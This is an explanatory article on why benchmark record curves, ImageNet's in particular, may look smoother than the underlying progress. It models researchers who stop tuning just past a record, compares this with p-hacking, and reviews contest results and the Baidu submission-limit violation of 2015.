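# Why benchmark records can look smoother than the progress behind them: the stop-at-threshold effect

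## What is the stop-at-threshold effect?

The stop-at-threshold effect is a proposed reason why published progress in machine learning can look steadier than the research behind it. Researchers who want to announce a record on a standard test have to beat the previous best score. If they stop improving their system soon after they beat it, a method that could have won by a wide margin is published as a narrow win. A chart of the best published scores then climbs in small steps, even when the ideas behind it were large advances. AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt gave this account in *Researcher incentives cause smoother progress on benchmarks*, a short post on the forum LessWrong in late 2021, using image recognition as his example.

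### Benchmarks, records and record curves

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them, used to compare different systems on equal terms. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) adds a social condition, that a dataset and a metric become a benchmark when a community of researchers adopts them as its shared way of comparing methods. The paper traces the practice to work on speech recognition and machine translation in the 1980s, when Fred Jelinek at IBM and Charles Wayne at DARPA, the US defence research agency, promoted public training data, a common task and a referee to score the entries. Until then, results had come out about twice a year. Now researchers could test their experiments every hour and follow steady progress through small measured gains, although breakthroughs stayed rare. Frequent scoring matters to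 the stop-at-threshold effect because researchers can stop just past a record only if they know their score while they are still working.

The state of the art, or record, is the best score published on a benchmark up to a given date. The record curve plots this score over time. It never gets worse, because a worse result leaves the record unchanged. The record margin is the amount by which a new record beats the previous one.

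Researchers have good reason to want a benchmark record. Models that set records win wide recognition, according to Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) lists a state-of-the-art result among the key factors in peer review, which journals and conferences use to choose what to publish. Even a narrow win can set a record, and some wins are so narrow that they may be noise. The same paper cites a review of the leaderboard for MS MARCO, a text-search benchmark, which found no significant difference between the top three models.

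Not every record curve is smooth. Ott and colleagues took results from Papers with Code, at the time the largest central collection of benchmark scores, and used a clustering algorithm to sort 1,079 record curves by shape. The largest group, 460 curves, looked most like continuous growth. Another 378 rose early and then flattened out, and the remaining 241 stayed nearly flat for a while before rising sharply. Steady growth was the most common pattern but covered fewer than half the curves, so any explanation of why records rise gradually must also allow for those that jump. Because the algorithm sorted curves by overall shape, a curve in the steady group may still contain a large step or two. Their example of continuous growth was ImageNet, which is also Greenblatt's case.

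### How ImageNet counts errors

ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million labelled photographs in over 20,000 categories, according to *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of AI tests. From 2010, its organisers ran a yearly contest on a subset of 1,000 categories. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014) reports that the 2012 to 2014 contests used 1.3 million training images, 50,000 validation images, and 100,000 test images whose labels the organisers withheld. Most of that paper's experiments were scored on the validation images and only some were sent to the official server, which shows how closely a team could track its own score before publishing. *LEGOBench* (2024), a dataset built partly from Papers with Code, reports 863 entries on one ImageNet leaderboard there, compared with an average of six per leaderboard.

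The contest's main measure was top-5 error. Each photograph has only one official label, although it may show several things. Russakovsky and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, give the example of a picture labelled "strawberry" that also contains an apple: a system has no means of knowing which of the two to name. The organisers therefore let a system make five guesses per image and counted it right if any of the five matched the label. For N images, the error is

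error = (1/N) × Σᵢ minⱼ dᵢⱼ

where dᵢⱼ is 0 if guess j for image i matches the label and 1 if it does not. The minimum over the five guesses is 0 as soon as one of them is correct, so the formula gives the share of images on which all five guesses miss. On 100,000 test images, a top-5 error of 5% means 5,000 pictures missed. A trained human annotator scored about the same, 5.1%, a figure that *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) quotes as its point of comparison. Top-1 error, which allows a single guess, is stricter, but the organisers found that both measures put the entries in the same order, and from 2012 they used top-5 error alone.

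A fall in error can be measured in percentage points or relative to the old error, and the two measures can rank the same gains differently. Points count how many more pictures in every hundred the new system gets right, while the relative error reduction is the share of the remaining mistakes that it removes. In 2012 the winning error fell from the previous year's 25.8% to 16.4%, a drop of 9.4 points and a relative reduction of 36%. In 2014, Russakovsky and colleagues report, the winning error almost halved from 11.7%. That drop was smaller in points, at less than six, but larger in relative terms, at nearly 50%.

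The choice between percentage points and relative reduction matters most late in a benchmark's life. Once the error is down to 5%, no method can reduce it by more than five points, so a curve drawn in points has to end in small steps whatever the researchers do. The first reply under Greenblatt's post raised this problem and added that some of the official labels are surely wrong, which puts the practical floor above zero. A flat tail in percentage points is therefore weak evidence for any theory of researchers' behaviour. Relative reduction is the fairer measure there, but near the floor it can make a few hundred more correctly classified images look like a great advance.

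### Greenblatt's argument

Greenblatt starts from the look of the ImageNet record curve, which he finds pretty smooth, especially over the seven years before he wrote. Beside it he sets a list of the advances that should account for most of the improvement, and the list has only ten entries:

- batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network during training
- better schedules for the learning rate, the size of each training step
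- residual connections, shortcuts that carry a signal past some of a network's layers
- MBConv, an economical building block for image networks
- neural architecture search, in which a program looks for good network designs
- ReLU, a simple function applied to each artificial neuron's output
- attention, which lets a network weigh parts of its input against one another
- augmentation, or training on altered copies of the images
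- other tweaks to the training process
- more compute, meaning more processing power spent on training

Greenblatt's companion post, *Potential gears level explanations of smooth progress*, explains why this is odd. If a field has had few meaningful advances, each should produce a spike in performance, but performance in many areas seems to have improved fairly steadily. Greenblatt says he does not argue for either claim.

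The claim that there were few advances is the weaker half of the puzzle. Some entries on the list, such as learning-rate schedules, augmentation schemes and "other tweaks", each cover many small inventions spread over years, and compute grows more or less continuously. Without these entries, about six discrete ideas remain. Those six could still have produced spikes, so the puzzle remains, but much of the smooth curve may need no special explanation.

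For the rest, Greenblatt suggests that researchers chasing records behave as a control system, which keeps a quantity on course by correcting deviations, as a thermostat does. He takes the comparison from Scott Alexander's *Does Reality Drive Straight Lines On Graphs* (2019). Alexander's main case is Moore's Law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip. Chip makers noticed the trend and committed to it. When one technique advanced quickly, they could relax a little elsewhere, and when one got stuck, they put more resources into it, so no single invention visibly changed the trend. Alexander also imagines voters who insist that the air get 2% cleaner every year. After a 10% improvement in one year, campaigners lose interest and nothing happens for five years, but a year with only 1% brings an emergency measure to make up the difference.

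The parallel with benchmarks is only partial. ImageNet researchers try to pass a threshold that moves each time somebody passes it, rather than hit a set yearly rate of improvement. Within a single project, the pressure does work in both directions, because a team whose new method falls short of the record has reason to keep refining it, and a team that has already passed the record has less reason to go on. That would keep record margins small, but it would not make new records come at regular intervals, which a smooth curve also needs.

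Greenblatt's one worked example is the paper that introduced batch normalisation. He considers the technique a relatively large advance, but the paper lowered the record top-5 error only from 4.94% to 4.82%. He thinks the researchers probably stopped improving their result once they had the record. He concludes that smooth progress on benchmarks is a poor guide to how smooth AI progress will be in a future where far more money is at stake and researchers' incentives may be quite different.

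He labels the post "likely" and says it isn't thorough because he wanted to write it quickly. He grants that growing compute explains part of the smoothness, but he doesn't estimate how much of the rest comes from incentives. He expects the pattern to fail when it is easy to beat the record by a large amount. He thinks this is uncommon, though ResNet, the network that introduced residual connections, was probably an example. In a footnote he calls the ImageNet record itself mostly meaningless, so he is using it to illustrate how records behave, not to measure the field's progress.

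Alexander also said of the original idea that he did not know how to distinguish a trend that people are holding straight from one on which the supposed cause has no effect. He worried that people could use control systems to excuse any failure to find an effect. The stop-at-threshold effect has the same problem. If a small record margin counts as a sign that the authors stopped early, and a large one counts as an easy exception, no set of margins could count against the theory, so it needs evidence from somewhere other than the curve.

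### Three claims in one

Suppose the record error is 5.0%, and a team has a new method that would reach 4.0% if they kept working on it until further work brought little improvement. Call that 4.0% the method's attainable score. The team gets to 4.8%, sees that it holds the record, and writes the paper. The published result is a 4% relative reduction in error, although the method could have achieved 20%.

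Three separate claims are at work in this story:

- **Authors stop early.** Once past the record, they end their work on the score while it is still well short of what the method could reach.
- **Stopping early shrinks record margins.** Had the authors carried on, the typical new record would have beaten the old one by noticeably more.
- **The record curve therefore hides jumps.** Some methods brought a sudden large improvement in the attainable score, and the curve shows a gentle slope in its place.

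Each can be true while the next is false. The team might stop as soon as it passes the record, but if the best score its method could reach was 4.75%, stopping early gave up almost no improvement. Or the margin might shrink from 1.0 point to 0.2, but a rival group might then use the same method and publish 4.0% a month later. On a ten-year chart, those two papers would look like one sharp drop, so the jump would still be visible.

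A record margin of 0.2 points could mean that the researchers stopped early or that they kept working until they could get no more from the method. Greenblatt's batch normalisation figures establish a small margin, which he interprets as meaning that the researchers could have gone much further and chose not to. In every such case, the attainable score is unknown, and it is hard to recover because nobody did the work that would have revealed it.

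### Stopping, withholding and slicing

Two other practices would also make a large advance look small in print. A team that reaches 4.0% might keep the result to itself, for commercial reasons or to stay ahead of rivals. Or it might spread the result over several papers, reporting 4.7% in spring, 4.4% in autumn and 4.0% the year after. In both cases the better system already exists, and the team would have a record of it in its logs. Under the stop-at-threshold effect, the better system has not been built, and the last 0.8 points of improvement are not made until somebody, quite possibly outside the original team, finds a reason to pursue them.

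Stopping early also requires no secrecy or strategy. A researcher with a publishable result and another idea waiting may decide that two more months of tuning would be a poor use of time. This makes stopping early more plausible than widespread hoarding of results, but harder to document, because it leaves no hidden results to find.

Leaderboards can also have the opposite effect and encourage developers to inflate their scores. *Leaderboard Incentives* (2026) models a contest in which each developer has a system of unknown underlying quality and can raise its score by putting resources into benchmark-specific improvements, known as "benchmaxxing". The concern is that published scores then overstate the quality of the systems. The two distortions can occur together, because a team may tune its system narrowly to the test and still stop as soon as it holds the record. Which pressure is stronger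 probably depends on what the developer wants from the score. Someone who needs a paper accepted can stop at a narrow win, while a company that sells its model on its rank has reason to keep raising its score, since a competitor can overturn a small lead.

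## How can a stopping rule turn one large advance into many small records?

How far a team goes past a record depends on how much beating it is worth, how much value each further improvement adds, and how many resources that improvement takes. A simple model of this choice shows when a team will stop just past the record and how a series of such teams affects the record curve.

### Where a team stops

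Suppose that passing the record earns a fixed reward F, such as an accepted paper, and that each percentage point beyond it earns a small extra reward b. Write m for the record margin in points and C(m) for the total cost of reaching that margin, in researchers' time and computing. The team's payoff is

F + b × m − C(m) if m is above zero, and

−C(m) if m is zero or less.

Each improvement costs more than the one before, because teams make the easy improvements first.

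A team behind the record earns nothing from a better score until it passes the record, so it compares F with the whole remaining cost of passing and gives up if the cost is higher. Once it has passed, it keeps F whatever it does next, so F no longer affects its decision. It then compares only the extra reward for a slightly better score with the extra cost of achieving it, and stops when the cost is higher.

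Suppose the record error is 5.0%. A team has a new method that starts at 5.3%, has an attainable error of 3.8%, and improves in steps of 0.15 points. The first step takes a week, and each later step takes a quarter of a week longer than the one before. Holding the record is worth ten weeks of work to the team, and each step beyond the old record adds half a week's worth. The third step brings the error to 4.85% and breaks the record after 3.75 weeks. A fourth step would take 1.75 weeks and add only half a week's worth, so the team stops and writes the paper. Its record margin is 0.15 points, and another 1.05 points are left for somebody else.

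If F doubles to twenty weeks, the team still stops at 4.85%. The larger reward only attracts teams that start further behind and would otherwise have given up. Raising b does change where the team stops. If each extra step is worth 2.4 weeks, the team continues to 4.40%, where the next step would take 2.5 weeks. If each is worth more than 3.25 weeks, the team continues to 3.8%. Large margins therefore depend on whether a wide win is rewarded noticeably more than a narrow one, and fierce competition for records does not produce them by itself.

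The same comparison applies to the exception in Greenblatt's *Researcher incentives cause smoother progress on benchmarks*, where a method makes it easy to beat the record by a large amount. If each step just past the record took two days, the team would continue even if the reward for that step were worth only half a week of work. But when a rival may publish first, every extra week risks losing F, so a team may stop even though the next step would otherwise be worth taking.

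### Researchers who stop at significance

Economists have modelled a similar decision. A result is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce one so strong, by convention less than 5% of the time. Journals prefer significant results, so researchers may try one sample or analysis after another until they get one, a practice known as p-hacking. McCloskey and Michaillat (2020), in *Critical Values Robust to P-hacking*, model a researcher who collects one dataset after another, tests each, and can submit the best result so far. The researcher is rewarded more for a significant result than an insignificant one, but no more for a very strong result than a barely significant one. The researcher therefore stops at the first significant result, or at the deadline if none appears.

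Let S be the chance that a single attempt comes out significant when there is no real effect, and γ (gamma) the chance of finishing an attempt before the deadline. The average number of attempts is then

1 / (1 − γ × (1 − S)).

McCloskey and Michaillat set γ at 80%, based on how many approved or funded studies in medicine and social science never produced results. With S at 5%, researchers make 4.2 attempts on average, and 21% of the reported studies of non-existent effects come out significant, about four times the intended share. Bringing that share back to 5% requires a threshold that a single attempt would pass only 1% of the time. Researchers respond by making more attempts, 4.8 on average. They work longer to pass the harder test, but they still have no reason to continue afterwards, just as the benchmark team had none when F was larger.

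The paper also adds a cost to each attempt. The researcher still keeps going after a failure if the cost is below γ × S times the extra reward for significance, or 4% of that reward with the numbers above. The cost is the same for every attempt and the researcher still stops at the threshold, so a flat reward beyond the threshold is enough to make people stop there, even without rising costs. Similarly, in the benchmark model, a team with b at zero stops as soon as it holds the record, whether or not its costs rise. When b is above zero, rising costs determine how far past the record the team goes.

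Benchmark work differs from the basic significance model in how results improve. In the model, every attempt is a fresh draw, so the one that passes may pass by a lot. A benchmark team builds each version on the last, so its score rises gradually and passes the record by roughly the size of one step. This makes narrow wins more likely than they would be with fresh draws. McCloskey and Michaillat also consider researchers who keep adding data to the same sample under the same stopping rule, which is closer to how a benchmark team works.

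Stopping at significance also leads journals to publish effects that are too large or do not exist, while stopping at a record makes a good method look weaker than it is. When a real effect exists and a study has at least an 80% chance of detecting it, the researcher in the model needs fewer than 1.25 attempts on average, so there is almost no p-hacking. Similarly, a strong new method passes the benchmark record early, and how much of its strength is published depends on whether its authors stop there.

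Some scientists admit to stopping when they reach a threshold. McCloskey and Michaillat cite a survey of 5,964 psychologists at major US universities, in which 16% of respondents said they had ended data collection earlier than planned because they already had the result they wanted, and 56% said they had checked whether their results were significant before deciding whether to collect more data. These rates can't be applied to machine learning, because a psychologist who stops early breaks a norm by departing from a planned sample size, while a benchmark team usually has no planned amount of tuning. Stopping early therefore doesn't hurt the team's reputation and probably comes more easily.

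### One advance, eight records

One team that stops early produces one record with a small margin. A large advance becomes a series of small records only if other teams adopt the method and stop early too. The following example is also invented.

A new method cuts the attainable error from 5.0% to 3.8%, an improvement of 1.2 points. Each team using it stops once it beats the previous record by 0.15 points, and a new record appears every two months. The first paper reports 4.85%, and the later ones report 4.70%, 4.55%, 4.40%, 4.25%, 4.10%, 3.95% and 3.80%. This one advance produces eight records over fourteen months, though a team willing to do the work could have reached 3.80% at the start.

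Each new record earns another F, so once somebody has published 4.85%, a team can earn the reward by reaching 4.70%. With the earlier figures, the last step from 3.95% to 3.80% takes 3.25 weeks. The improvement alone is worth only half a week of work, which wouldn't justify the step, but a new record is worth ten weeks. The field can therefore get everything out of the method, even though no single team had reason to. This requires each team to publish enough detail for the next one to start where it stopped.

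If the advance were half as large, so that the attainable error fell only to 4.4%, the first four records would be exactly the same, at the same two-month intervals. The slope would still be 0.075 points a month, but the run would end after four records instead of eight. A larger advance makes the run of records longer, while the size of the steps and the steepness of the slope depend on where teams stop and how often they publish. If twice as many groups joined in and a record appeared every month, the slope would double even with no new ideas.

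A reader could work out the size of an advance by waiting for its run of records to end, but only if no other advance arrives first. Suppose a second advance comes in month ten and lowers the attainable error from 3.8% to 3.2%. The records continue at the same pace, and by month 22 there have been twelve of them. A single advance of 1.8 points at the beginning would have produced the same twelve records on the same dates, so nobody could tell from the curve alone whether the field had one large advance or two smaller ones.

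How well the slope hides the jump also depends on how many years the chart covers. A drop of 1.2 points in fourteen months looks gentle on a two-year chart. On a ten-year chart, with a flat record on either side, it would look short and steep, and most readers would correctly guess that something important had happened. The curve looks smooth over a decade only if advances overlap or follow each other closely.

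A commenter on Greenblatt's post makes the related point that researchers' incentives add data points to the curve but do not seem to prevent discontinuous progress. The worked example supports this, because the attainable error fell by 1.2 points as soon as the method existed, and the stopping rule changed only the dates on which the fall appeared in the literature.

### If one team in five keeps going

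The series of eight records requires every team but the last to stop early. Suppose instead that one team in five works to the limit of the method, perhaps because it wants the best system for its own use, and that the teams' habits are independent. The jump then stays hidden through the first three papers only if all three teams stop early, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. In the other 49% of cases, one of the three publishes 3.80% and lowers the record by at least 0.9 points in a single step.

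The full staircase of eight records is even less likely, at 21%, because the first seven teams must all stop early. The eighth ends at 3.80% whether or not it stops early. On average, there would be about four records. The table gives the same two probabilities for other shares of thorough teams.

| Share of teams that work to the limit | Jump hidden through three papers | All eight small records appear |
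|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 86% | 70% |
| 1 in 5 | 51% | 21% |
| 1 in 2 | 13% | under 1% |

Stopping early can therefore hide large jumps for long only if nearly all researchers do it, because one who keeps going exposes whatever is left of the jump.

Thorough work takes time, which partly preserves the smoothing effect. With the invented figures, a team that passes 4.85% and carries on to 3.80% needs another 17.5 weeks, about four months. Quicker teams will have published 4.70% and perhaps 4.55% by then. This makes the jump smaller but still visible, because the thorough team lowers the record by at least 0.75 points, five times the usual margin.

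Independence is the more doubtful assumption. If researchers share supervisors, reviewers and deadlines, they may nearly all stop early, and the jump would stay hidden for longer than in the table. But a method with a lot of room for improvement may also attract people who like to see how far it will go, in which case the largest hidden jumps would come out soonest.

### Is this a control system?

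Greenblatt takes the control-system comparison from Alexander's essay *Does Reality Drive Straight Lines On Graphs*, which responds to the common argument that a law did nothing if a trend looks the same before and after it. Alexander points out that, by the same reasoning, none of the inventions behind the shrinking transistor did anything either. For example, a new way of printing chips with ultraviolet lasers appeared in 1980 and had no visible effect on the trend.

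The stopping model acts partly like a control system, because a better method leads to less tuning, but its response to a shortfall is weaker. A team that falls short of the record keeps working only up to the value of F and then gives up, and nobody else has committed to the trend as the chip makers had. The incentives limit the size of each gain but don't guarantee another, so the record stands if good ideas run out.

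The two-month intervals in the worked example are an assumption. If the intervals were random with the same average, the fourteen months could easily be nine or nineteen. For records to arrive regularly, there would need to be many teams at work and a steady supply of methods that could still be improved.

Alexander's essay is more useful for suggesting where to look for the missing effect. In his clean-air example, a new anti-pollution technology might lower car prices and leave the pollution trend unchanged, because politicians would no longer need to regulate cars so strictly. If car makers also held prices steady by skimping on safety, the technology might instead reduce deaths from accidents. Similarly, an advance on a benchmark should save effort. Teams that adopt a strong method should reach the record with less tuning, less computing, or a smaller ensemble (a group of trained networks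 whose predictions the team averages). If record-breaking papers in a field took just as much work after a supposed breakthrough as before, that would count against the theory.

He also acknowledged that some events are too big for any control system, such as a single discovery that shrinks transistors by a factor of a thousand. In the stopping model, however, the pattern breaks when improvements beyond the record take little work, whatever the size of the advance. A large advance that takes weeks of work for every tenth of a point still appears as a narrow win.

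The essay's pollution chart marked amendments that Congress passed in 1990, but a commenter noted that the standards for the four pollutants on it dated from the 1970s and that the amendments had left them unchanged. If that is right, the trend continued through 1990 because little had changed for those pollutants, and no control system is needed to explain it. A smooth record curve calls for the same check. If a method spread slowly, or was a smaller advance than people remember, there was no jump for a stopping rule to hide.

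### What the effect needs and what it predicts

In the model, one large advance turns into many small records only under five conditions. The team must know both the record and its own score while it works. The reward must jump at the record and grow slowly after it. The method must be able to go well beyond the record, but each further step must take more effort than the extra reward is worth. Improvements must come in small pieces, because a single change worth a whole point would carry the team far past the record before it could stop. Finally, nearly all the teams that use the method must behave the same way. Benchmarks where any of these conditions fails should have more visible jumps.

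The stopping model also requires a large advance. Greenblatt's companion post, *Potential gears level explanations of smooth progress*, lists ways progress could be smooth without anyone stopping early, such as different people improving many parts of a system at once, or many small discoveries. Either would produce a curve like the one in the worked example. Three predictions of the stopping model can help distinguish it from these alternatives.

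The stop-at-threshold effect predicts that record margins bunch just above zero, with few wide wins. This is the easiest prediction to check but the least informative, because a field of small discoveries would also produce mostly narrow wins. Bunching would be stronger evidence if margins were narrow even for methods that everyone later regarded as major.

If teams stop once they beat the record, a new method should also improve on a team's own baseline, meaning the same system without the method, by more than it improves on the record. In the invented case, the team might have an error of 6.5% without the method and 4.85% with it. The method then lowers the team's error by 1.65 points but the record by only 0.15. A weak baseline could also produce this gap. If a team spends little time on its baseline, any addition will look good, and a method that helps a weak system may do much less for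 a strong one. The comparison is therefore most useful when the baseline is close to the old record.

The third and last prediction is that the same method soon yields further records, from its original authors or from others. In the worked example, seven more follow within fourteen months. If the first team had taken the method to its limit, later teams would need a new idea or more computing power to beat the record. This makes the third prediction the best test of whether authors stopped early, provided that the later papers changed little except the amount of tuning. A follow-up that also doubled the size of the network or added a second invention would not settle the question. If several groups tried hard to improve on a narrow record with the same method and similar resources, and gained almost nothing, the first team had probably already reached the attainable score.

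## How smooth is the record of ImageNet errors?

The ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC) ran every year from 2010 to 2017, and the organisers released each year's results on a single day. Between contests, research groups published further records in their own papers. The curve of winning error rates has a different shape from the curve of records in papers, and both look different when improvements are measured in percentage points rather than in relative terms.

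### The yearly winners

*Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC) 2017*, the organisers' closing overview (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2017), gives the winning errors in round figures, from 28% in the first year to 2.3% in the last. The table below uses less rounded values. Those for 2010 and 2011 come from *Deep Residual Learning* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015), a slide deck by the 2015 winners. Those for 2012 to 2014 come from *Deep Image* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2015), and those for 2015 to 2017 from results and slides on the ImageNet site.

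| Year | Winning top-5 error | Fall in points | Relative error reduction | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | – | – | 35 |
| 2011 | 25.8% | 2.4 | 9% | 15 |
| 2012 | 16.42% | 9.4 | 36% | 29 |
| 2013 | 11.74% | 4.7 | 29% | 81 |
| 2014 | 6.66% | 5.1 | 43% | 123 |
| 2015 | 3.567% | 3.1 | 46% | 157 |
| 2016 | 2.991% | 0.6 | 16% | 172 |
| 2017 | 2.251% | 0.7 | 25% | 115 |

Rounding affects the last two reductions in the table. Park and colleagues report them as 16.7% and 23.3%, the values calculated from the rounded errors, but the exact errors give 16.1% and 24.7%.

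In percentage points, the curve drops steeply in 2012 and is almost flat by 2016, and the largest fall is sixteen times the smallest. In relative terms, the largest fall is only about five times the smallest. The four contests from 2012 to 2015 look fairly regular, with an average reduction of 39%. Progress in those contests was steady, but the steps were large, since the winning error fell by more than a quarter in each of them.

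Part of the apparent slowdown in the last two contests comes from their timing. According to ImageNet, the organisers released the 2014 results on 18 August and the 2015 results on 10 December, nearly sixteen months later. The next two gaps were only nine and a half and ten months, because the 2016 results came out in September and the 2017 results in July. At a yearly rate, the last three reductions in error are about 38%, 20% and 30%. The pace dropped after 2015, but by less than it appears to in the table.

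More competition did not make the yearly falls in error larger. The 2016 contest had the most entries, 172, and the smallest relative reduction in error since 2011.

### One team's jump or everybody's

The runner-up's result shows that the large fall in error in 2012 depended on a single team. The winner was AlexNet, a deep neural network entered under the name SuperVision. Wu and colleagues list the second-placed system at 26.17% error, slightly worse than the previous year's winner, so without AlexNet the record would not have improved that year. An ImageNet analysis of the 2012 results found that AlexNet beat the runner-up on nearly all of the 1,000 categories. A year later, the top three systems all had errors below 14%, lower than AlexNet's.

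The drop in error in 2015 was different because two teams achieved almost the same result. In ImageNet's results, the winner, ResNet, had an error of 3.567%, and a team called ReCeption had 3.581%, a gap of 0.014 points, or 14 pictures out of 100,000. Without ResNet, the winning error would still have fallen by 46%. The third team was a full point behind, at 4.581%.

The 2016 contest was close again. ImageNet's table lists the winning team, Trimps-Soushen, with an error of 2.991%, and two more teams within 0.06 percentage points. In 2017 even the fourth-placed team, at 2.962%, beat the 2016 winner. By then, several teams at once could build a system good enough to set a record, and the winner was often only marginally better than the runner-up.

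The shape of an error curve depends heavily on what the organisers chose to score, as a second task in the same contest shows. In localisation, a system must both name the main object and draw a box around it. Park and colleagues give the winning errors from 2011 to 2017 as 43%, 34%, 30%, 25%, 9%, 7.7% and 6.2%. The error fell by 12% to 21% in each of the three contests after 2011, then by 64% in 2015. Even the 2015 runner-up, at 12.3%, halved the previous year's winning error. This jump is obvious on the localisation curve, but 2015 looks like just another good year on the classification curve, although the two tasks used the same test pictures and the same team won both.

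### Was AlexNet a discontinuity?

AlexNet is the most obvious candidate for a jump in the classification series. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, tested it in *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*, part of a wider investigation of sudden technological progress. The group measures a discontinuity as the number of years of progress, at the earlier rate, that arrived at once beyond what the trend predicted for that date. It found no discontinuity of more than ten years.

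The answer depends on the scale. For any scale g, the contest figures reproduce the group's results if the size of the jump is

(g(2012) − g(2011)) / (g(2011) − g(2010)) − 1,

where the subtracted 1 is the year of progress that was due anyway. For the plain error rate, the numerator is 9.4 points and the denominator 2.4, so AlexNet was about three years ahead of the trend. For the logarithm of the error, on which equal relative reductions count as equal steps, it was four years ahead. For the inverse, 1 divided by the error, it was six. AI Impacts considers the last two scales more plausible, because getting from 50% to 49% should be easier than halving an error of 2%.

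On the plain scale, no result could have reached the test's ten-year threshold. The error in 2011 was 25.8%, and the earlier trend was a fall of 2.4 points a year, so even a system with no errors would have been only 9.75 years ahead of the trend.

The other two scales have no such ceiling, but all three rest on a trend drawn through two points. AI Impacts acknowledges that the shape of the curve before AlexNet is therefore "entirely ambiguous" and treats it as a straight line for simplicity. Whether AlexNet looks like a modest jump or a historic one depends on the 2010 winner's error rate. If it had been 27.2% instead of 28.2%, the earlier trend would have been slower, and AlexNet would have been just over ten years ahead on the inverse scale. If it had been 30%, AlexNet would have been only three years ahead.

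Two details of the data add to the doubt. AlexNet's team also reported an error of 15.3% for a variant of the network, and AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) uses that figure. The 16.42% in the table is for an entry that used only the contest's own training images. Using 15.3% instead increases the jump on the inverse scale from six years to seven. The categories also changed in 2012, when the organisers replaced some of them with dog breeds to test whether systems could make finer distinctions. The classification data stayed the same from then on. If the new categories were harder, the comparison with 2011 understates what AlexNet achieved.

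The finding is best read as a failure to detect an extreme discontinuity in data that could hardly have established one. Progress in 2012 was still not smooth, since the winning error fell about four times as far as it had the year before, and one team was responsible for the whole drop.

### Records between two contests

When the organisers released the 2014 results, they also opened a test server, which let anyone send in guesses for the test images and get back an error rate. Research groups could now set records at any time of year. From then until the 2015 results, the published record fell five times.

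| Date | System | Top-5 test error | Record margin in points | Relative error reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2014 | GoogLeNet (contest winner) | 6.66% | – | – |
| January 2015 | Deep Image, first version | 5.98% | 0.68 | 10% |
| February 2015 | PReLU-nets | 4.94% | 1.04 | 17% |
| February 2015 | Batch normalisation | 4.82% | 0.12 | 2% |
| May 2015 | Deep Image, later version | 4.58% | 0.24 | 5% |
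| December 2015 | ResNet (contest winner) | 3.57% | 1.01 | 22% |

The margins in the table compare each result with the one before it. The papers often used a more flattering comparison. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, which introduced PReLU-nets, reports a 26% improvement, and Wu and colleagues report 31%. Both percentages are correct, but they are measured from GoogLeNet, the most recent contest winner, rather than from the standing record. Reading the papers' headline percentages as record margins would make the curve seem much more jagged than it was.

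All six figures are errors on the test images, so the comparison is fair in that respect. Mixing in validation errors would change the comparison. The batch-normalised ensemble had an error of 4.9% on the validation images and 4.82% on the test images, a difference nearly as large as the margin by which it set the record. AI Impacts, on its page about human performance, credits ResNet with passing the human level of 5.1% at an error of 4.5%, but that is the validation error of a single ResNet network. PReLU-nets had already passed the human level on the test images ten months earlier.

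The use of ensembles matters even more. Wu and colleagues list errors for both the best single networks and the full ensembles. These were 5.71% and 4.94% for PReLU-net, 5.82% and 4.82% for batch normalisation, and 5.40% and 4.58% for Deep Image. Some of each gap may come from a switch between validation and test images, but the ensembles appear to be worth between 0.8 and 1.0 percentage points. That is several times the margin by which either batch normalisation or the second Deep Image result set the record. In a ranking of single networks, batch normalisation would not have held the record, because PReLU-net was slightly better.

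### What became of the Deep Image results

For its Deep Image project, the Chinese internet company Baidu built a supercomputer with 144 graphics processors. The team trained large networks on high-resolution pictures and many altered copies of them, with shifted colours, darkened edges or lens distortion. The final system averaged six networks. Wu and colleagues call the approach "brute force" and accept that others might get the same results with less computing and more human effort.

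The paper's May version went online just before the test server's organisers discovered that one group had opened several accounts to evade the limit of two submissions a week. ImageNet (2015) announced the violation on 19 May and named Baidu in a fuller notice on 2 June. Between 28 November 2014 and 13 May 2015, the team had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions, more than 40 of them in five days in March. The rules would have allowed about 48 over the whole period.

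The organisers explained how extra submissions can lower a reported error without improving the system. A team can submit many near-identical versions and publish whichever happens to score best. It can also use test scores to choose which ideas to pursue, so that the system gradually adapts to those particular pictures. The organisers told the Baidu team that its results were not directly comparable with anyone else's and asked it not to use the server or enter the contest for twelve months. The team's leader, Ren Wu, apologised for what he called a mistake and said he and his colleagues were still reviewing the results. They added a note to the paper, according to VentureBeat's *Baidu apologizes for exceeding submission limit for ImageNet challenge* (2015).

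To estimate roughly what luck alone could have contributed, suppose the team had submitted 200 systems, each with a true error of 4.6%, and that the systems made their mistakes independently. On 100,000 pictures, chance would typically move a score by about 0.07 percentage points, and the best of the 200 would look about 0.18 points better than it was. Versions of one system make mostly the same mistakes, so luck probably had a smaller effect, but months of choosing ideas by their test scores could have added to the apparent improvement. Excess submissions might therefore account for most of the 0.24-point margin over batch normalisation, but they are much less likely to explain the whole improvement from 5.98% to 4.58%.

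Later comparisons left the result out. The table comparing ResNet with earlier systems, as copied in 1Cademy's *Evaluate ResNet models with other state-of-the-art models for ImageNet Classification*, goes straight from batch normalisation's 4.82% error to ResNet's 3.57%. This omission raises ResNet's margin from 1.01 percentage points to 1.25, or from 22% to 26% of the earlier system's error rate.

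The January result has received less attention, but it also falls within the period of excess submissions. A cautious reader would drop both. Only three records remain after GoogLeNet: PReLU-nets with a reduction of 26%, batch normalisation with 2% and ResNet with 26%. The descent from 6.66% to 3.57% had looked gradual, but without the two dropped results it consists of two large steps with a tiny one between them.

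The Deep Image team also did not stop once it had a record. It took the record in January, lost it in February, and in May reported an error 23% below its first result. This fits the idea that a newly published record can be well short of the attainable score, and that losing the record gives a team reason to resume work. But because the team broke the submission limit, nobody can say how much of the 23% was real.

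### After the contest

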